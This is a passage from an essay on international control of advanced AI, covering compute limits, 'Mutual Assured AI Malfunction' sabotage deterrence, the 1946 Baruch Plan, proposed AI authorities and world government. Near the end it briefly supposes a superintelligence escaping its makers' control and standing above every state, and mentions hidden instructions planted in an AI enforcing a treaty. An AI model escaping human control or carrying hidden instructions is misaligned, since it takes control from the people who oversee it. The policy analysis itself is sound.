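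At that rate, a model that needs *C* operations today will need *C* × 2^(−*t*/8) after *t* months. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four. In four years, about 1,100 H100 chips could do in six weeks what 70,000 do in six weeks now. They would use only about 1.5 megawatts, so it would be hard to tell their building from other small data centers in satellite images.

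The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 suggested that states could miss advances in AI if they watch only chips and data centers. Its developers needed far less money and equipment than American companies had spent on comparable models, and they gave better algorithms as one reason. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that senior American policymakers said the model surprised them. It argues that intelligence agencies should watch for new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data as closely as they watch chips and data centers.

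Better algorithms also make large data centers more powerful, so in an open race the country with the most chips would keep its advantage. An agreement removes this protection because the countries that obey it would not use all their chips. A cheater with a small hidden data center could then get ahead of everyone.

Governments could lower the compute limit each year as algorithms improve. Each reduction would bring more data centers under inspection, including those of ordinary businesses, and expose more unrelated secrets. Limiting research on algorithms would be harder still, because inspectors would have to monitor what researchers wrote and discussed. Compute limits would probably slow this research somewhat, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Compute limits could therefore delay dangerous systems, but a fixed limit would not prevent them permanently.

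### Sanctions without a higher authority

If the United States or China were caught violating an AI treaty, no court could force it to comply, and it could veto a punishment in the UN Security Council. The other parties would have to impose penalties themselves.

The simplest penalty for a violation is for the other parties to stop keeping the agreement too. Governments can also cut off goods that the violator needs, and the United States and China each depend on the other for some of the materials or technology used to make electronics. Iraq suspended its weapons programs while under sanctions but planned to restart them once the sanctions ended. Sanctions also work slowly. A country that lost access to new chips could keep using those it had, and if its leaders thought they were six months from superintelligence, they might not care much about next year's trade.

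### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would not wait for sanctions to work. A rival that built superintelligence could dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would know that its own project was vulnerable to sabotage, so none would dare to try for dominance.

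They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state could respond to a threatening project in increasingly severe ways:

1. It could spy on the developers and their communications.
2. It could secretly damage the project, for example by spoiling a training run.
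3. It could openly attack data centers or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It could attack them with missiles or other physical weapons.
5. It could attack many data centers at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Defending a project against all this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

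To keep the standoff stable, they also recommend that rivals tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. The threat of sabotage would also give each side a reason to accept inspections, since these could keep its rival from attacking data centers that only serve consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty to pause AI would work without verification and some threat of force behind it.

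### Could anyone tell when to act?

A government can only stop a dangerous project that it knows about. Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new algorithm and do nothing. Rivals would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it.

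Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose 5 percent of a rival's AI projects are dangerous. If analysts recognize 90 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones, only about a third of their alarms will be correct.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect verification to improve intelligence about rivals over time, and they think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept verification. This is a fair reply to critics who blame MAIM for the dangers of the race, but it does not show that a government in a crisis would have good enough information to decide whether to attack.

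Critics also doubt that rivals could agree on a red line, the point at which AI development would provoke sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise a similar objection, and Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it would be hard to identify who carried out an attack.

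Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, but they argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

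The power grid comparison is weak because everyone would notice a national blackout. AI research happens inside companies, and human involvement may shrink gradually, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a recursion had begun. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, and say that states could choose an earlier red line if that estimate is wrong. An earlier line would leave more time to act, but more ordinary research would cross it.

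### Would the threat deter anyone?

Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of RAND argue that sabotage may be a poor deterrent. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would have lost if a rival had destroyed it, so it may as well take the chance. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. The state should start if it thinks it has more than a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage. Unless the punishment goes beyond destroying the project, the saboteur has to be almost certain to succeed in order to deter the state.

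Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop the project. The state running the project would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. If it refused to negotiate as the pressure increased, its rivals would have better evidence that it wanted to dominate them. They also say that MAIM does not require retaliation or proof of who carried out the sabotage, because its purpose is to disable the project. However, the sabotaged state could retaliate against a country it wrongly suspected.

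Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the comparison with MAD is backwards, because nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable since neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Mazarr and his colleagues wrote that the likely result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

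Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacks can also make later verification harder. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into a secret program, and the United States did not learn how far it had advanced until after the Gulf War of 1991.

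The proposal can also create a security dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defense against a state trying to dominate the world, but that state might see its project as protection and the sabotage as the start of a war. To make its threat believable, each side would have to find ways into the other's data centers and power stations in advance, and neither could tell whether the other would use this access only against superintelligence.

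### When preventive attack becomes likely

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to attack a rival over AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyzes three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in each. A state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is a problem for MAIM, which focuses on states trying to prevent a monopoly.

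The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND research that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Officials who warn leaders about superintelligence to win their support for limits might therefore also make those leaders more willing to attack.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives reasons why China might not attack even if it were behind in AI. Its leaders might prefer to copy American advances and use them more effectively, in which case they would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller expects large attacks to be easier to deter because the victim would know who was responsible. Secret cyberattacks are harder to deter, but an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage.

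Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that neither would fully trust the promise, so he also wants both to improve their intelligence gathering, keep up with each other in AI and make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give governments time to adapt. If he is wrong and one country's AI suddenly starts improving much faster, the promise could quickly lose its value.

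Mazarr wants countries to hide and disperse parts of their AI industry so that no attack could destroy it, but this would make verification harder because a rival's inspectors and satellites would struggle to find the chips. Mueller warns that a state cannot fully protect its AI industry and also reassure rivals by leaving it vulnerable. He sees fewer drawbacks in spare capacity, which would help a country recover from sabotage, and in better ways to trace cyberattacks, which would help it identify the attacker. Neither would pose much of a threat to other countries.

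## Would an authority above states end the dilemma?

Inspections, sanctions and threats of sabotage all rely on rival states for enforcement, whereas a supranational authority would enforce the rules itself. Governments came closest to creating such an authority for a dangerous technology in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international agency own or manage all atomic work that could endanger world security.

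### An agency to own the atom

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States then had atomic bombs. The State Department formed a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. Its consultants, led by the public power administrator David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

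The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. They rejected a plan in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium for a bomb, and they thought no inspection system could reliably stop rival countries from diverting it. Under their proposal, countries could still generate power with material that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing does not work, though people at the time believed it did.

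Ownership by the authority would also make cheating easier to recognize. Inspectors enforcing a simple ban would have to judge what a country intended to do with its uranium. The consultants' plan would make any mine outside the authority's ownership illegal, so opening one would be a "red light" whatever its purpose. In Jervis's later terms, the consultants wanted the law to make peaceful and military activities distinguishable, because the technology did not.

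The authority would have had no army to protect states from attack. The consultants instead wanted to give states time to respond by spreading the authority's plants among countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could take over the plants on theirs.

### Who would disarm first, and who could veto

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN. Baruch kept the proposed authority. The consultants had wanted it to own uranium deposits, but Baruch left open how it would control different deposits. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had also avoided mentioning punishment so as not to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch thought it would be dishonest to leave punishment out. In his speech of June 14, *The Baruch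 Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no great power should be able to veto it. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, perhaps much sooner.

Baruch also said that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that his plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up little. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process partway and lost almost nothing. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had made a similar point to reassure Americans, promising that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

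Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations, according to the 1946 press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. They would discuss international controls afterwards, and the Security Council would keep its veto.

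The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that bans alone had failed before. Thirty countries had signed a 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons, yet the major powers had kept developing them and held large stocks during the war (*Soviet's Proposal*, another press report). Gromyko said in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection and that it could not guarantee peace (*Atomic Energy Control*).

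The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. A scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned that his government seemed to oppose all verification. On November 9 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On December 31 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed.

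### Could any offer have succeeded?

An authority above states would probably not end the dilemma. In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". In October 1946, another Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told an aide to Baruch that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

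The American government was not ready to take large risks either. It was rapidly sending its soldiers home and saw the bomb as its protection against the Soviet army in Europe. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, it tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. In their view, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by mid-1946.

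Any sequence of steps would have exposed one side. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have had to trust a government that was racing to build a bomb. The Soviet Union would have revealed possible targets to the only country with atomic bombs if it had opened its territory first. Smaller steps would have helped only up to a point, because hidden bombs matter more as other bombs disappear. Ten secret bombs add 1 percent to an arsenal of a thousand, but they give their owner a monopoly if all other bombs are gone.

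The dispute over the veto probably mattered less. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the veto made little difference, because the only real punishment for a great power that broke the agreement was war, and other countries could threaten war with or without a vote. So even if Baruch had won the argument, the authority he proposed would not have had the power over the Soviet Union that a government has over a citizen.

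The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded by requiring less of the great powers. Hatz describes research by Boudreaux and colleagues that contrasts it with the earlier Baruch Plan. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. The treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

### What would be harder with AI

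Governments controlled nearly all nuclear technology in 1946, and it had little commercial value. A world authority that owned all dangerous AI facilities would have to take over some of the world's largest companies and find a way to separate dangerous computing from everyday business computing.

An AI authority could still adopt the "red light" rule by making it illegal for anyone else to carry out very large training runs, but the rule would not cover a finished model. A country that seized a uranium plant in 1946 would still have needed months to make a bomb, and everyone would have known which plant it had taken. If a country copied a model's files, it might be able to use them the same day, and the theft might go unnoticed because the original would still be there. The warning time that the consultants offered would shrink to almost nothing.

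Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country has a secure second-strike capability, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima to convince the public of the danger. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less incompatible economic systems.

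### Four designs for AI

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several kinds of world authority or agreement for advanced AI. The proposals differ most in whether anyone could overrule the United States or China.

| Design | What it would control | Could it overrule a great power? |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection agency** | Safety checks on large AI projects | Only if the great powers gave up their exemptions and vetoes |
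| **Joint project** | All development of the most advanced AI | It could outvote any member except the United States |
| **Treaty banning superintelligence** | Large training runs, chips and some research | Other members could apply pressure |
| **Global convention** | Whatever its treaties covered | Not as first proposed |

In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI suggested an inspection agency for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognized nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections, and those five can also veto any punishment in the Security Council. An AI agency that copied this arrangement exactly would exempt the states that most need to reassure each other.

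The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill prefers a joint project, described in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and eight allies would found the project, ban all other frontier training in their countries, and eventually build superintelligence together. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity, and a promise that its members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

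The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. To stop the United States from seizing the project, every founder's leaders would have a switch to shut down its data centers. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree to unlock the weights.

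MacAskill chose an American majority because he thought the United States would not join otherwise. China could join, but not as a founder. Every decision needs at least a simple majority, so the other members could never pass anything the United States opposed. Boudreaux and colleagues' lesson from 1946 applies here, since a rival is unlikely to consider a plan fair if it locks in another country's lead.

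A treaty banning superintelligence would avoid the question of who runs the project, because there would be no project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would take about five years to complete a run of that size. The treaty would also outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues thought the ban would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but said the political will did not exist.

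Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued for such a ban in Persuasion in 2026. Members would outlaw superintelligence at home and use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build it. Miotti thinks no country has an interest in superintelligence being developed, even by itself. If governments believed this, much of their fear of a race would disappear without any higher authority. But if even one great power disagreed, the others would again have to try to sanction a country that is hard to sanction.

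MacAskill's more modest proposal, published by Forethought in January 2026, is a global convention. Experts would decide when AI progress had crossed a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and host negotiations. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

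The convention would postpone the hardest decisions until governments understood the danger better and could use more capable AI to help them think. The United States would probably still have the final say. MacAskill accepts that the plan would fail if progress took only days or weeks, and that a month might be too long if the leader was only a few months ahead. Rivals could also use the pause to steal the leader's models. And if the United States soon became far more powerful than everyone else, there might be no way to hold it to the agreements it had signed. He replies that negotiators could include ways to keep the agreements enforceable, such as moving later development into an international project.

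### World government and its alternatives

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that states without a common law are in a condition of war. People had escaped the same condition by accepting government, so by the same logic states seemed to need a world republic. But Kant thought that states would refuse to join one. He also feared that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

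Kant preferred a federation of free states that would protect its members' freedom without the power to coerce them. He expected republics to keep the peace more easily than monarchies, because their citizens would have to fight and pay for any war they approved. Such a federation might gradually build trust, but it would not solve a commitment problem, because a member that expected to gain by leaving could leave.

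Alexander Wendt, the constructivist who denied that anarchy has to produce enemies, later argued that it cannot last. In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), he predicted a world state within one or two hundred years. He gave two reasons:

- Weapons grow more destructive, which makes anarchy more costly.
- People and states also fight for recognition as equals, so no order that denies it to some of them is stable.

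Wendt's world state could keep national governments and even national armies, as long as it could direct a common response to threats. Another political scientist, Vaughn Shannon, objected in 2005 that calling any outcome inevitable leaves too little room for people's choices, which Wendt's earlier work had stressed. Wendt's timetable is also too slow to help governments that expect superintelligence within a decade.

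Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, proposed an alternative to both anarchy and hierarchy in *Bounding Power* (2007). In this arrangement, which he called "negarchy", members restrain one another so that nobody rules. His main example is the United States before 1861. The states gave up the right to conduct their own foreign policies but kept militias larger than the small federal army, and the Constitution divided power within the federal government.

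MacAskill's shared switches and divided model weights follow a similar principle. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments. Two governments could, in theory, give an AI system control of something both needed and instruct it to carry out their agreement. But each would first have to be sure that the other had not put hidden instructions in the system.

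### Capture, a last race and civil war

An authority that could enforce rules on the United States and China would have to be very powerful, and each country would fear what it might do under the other's influence. Waltz argued in his 1979 book that the stronger the members of a world government are, the more power it needs to protect them from each other, and the more they have to gain by controlling it.

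A simple model from economics shows how much this contest could cost. Suppose control of the authority is worth 100 to both Arland and Bressia, and each country's chance of winning it equals its share of their combined spending on the struggle. Each then does best to spend 25, so together they spend half of what control is worth. If the authority becomes twice as powerful and control is therefore worth twice as much, each spends 50. Strict limits on the authority would make it less worth capturing, which is a good reason to prefer Deudney's approach. But tighter limits could also leave the authority too weak to stop a great power.

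Countries would also have a reason to race before the authority began its work. Suppose it allots permanent votes in proportion to each member's compute on the founding day. Arland has 60 units and Bressia has 40. If Bressia adds 20, it gets half the votes, and Arland must add 30 to recover its 60 percent. A fixed formula that ignored current strength would remove this incentive, but the stronger country would have less reason to join. Fearon's commitment problem also applies, because a country that expected the new authority to weaken it permanently might prefer to fight while it still could.

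Conflict could continue under an authority above states. Waltz called world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He pointed out that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon were fought within states. The Taiping Rebellion in China may have killed 20 million people. Deudney's American example also ended in a civil war, which killed more than 600,000. When a government loses control, the groups under it can face a security dilemma of their own, as Posen argued in 1993 about the breakup of Yugoslavia.

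Most governments still keep the peace among their citizens most of the time. Sharing control of dangerous industries has also worked between former enemies. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority whose decisions bound them. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, wanted to make another war "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

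But France took little risk by joining. West Germany had no army, Allied troops occupied it, and the United States protected both countries. France and West Germany could create an authority because most of the danger between them had already passed. The United States and China would have to create one while each was still afraid of the other.

### Rule by one state

A single state might also end anarchy without the others' consent. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider how the first project to build AGI could become the government of the world. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project's leaders might be able to automate the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, and it would require AI progress to be very fast,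 long-lasting and concentrated in one project.

The American nuclear monopoly is a reason to doubt that a monopoly on advanced AI would let one state rule the world. In 1946 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept an international authority, even at the risk of war. The American government did not try. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Fearon argues that nuclear countermeasures could defeat even superintelligent planners, which suggests that an AI monopoly might also fall short of world rule.

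If one state did come to rule the others, they could no longer arm in response to its measures, so in a narrow sense the security dilemma would be over. They would still have good reason to be afraid, because their safety would depend on what the ruling state's leaders and their successors wanted. Kant expected a world despotism to collapse, and Wendt thought that people denied recognition would eventually undermine it. Both expectations may depend on rulers needing human soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A government that had automated this work would have less to fear from disobedience.

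Rendall and colleagues add that if the ruling state lost control of its superintelligence, the AI itself might stand above every state, including the one that made it.

The prospect of such rule could also cause conflict long before anyone achieved it. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries outside the leading project might steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. They recommend that the project share the benefits of AGI with these countries and credibly assure them that it will respect their sovereignty. But these assurances would be subject to the commitment problem, which would get worse as the project became more powerful.
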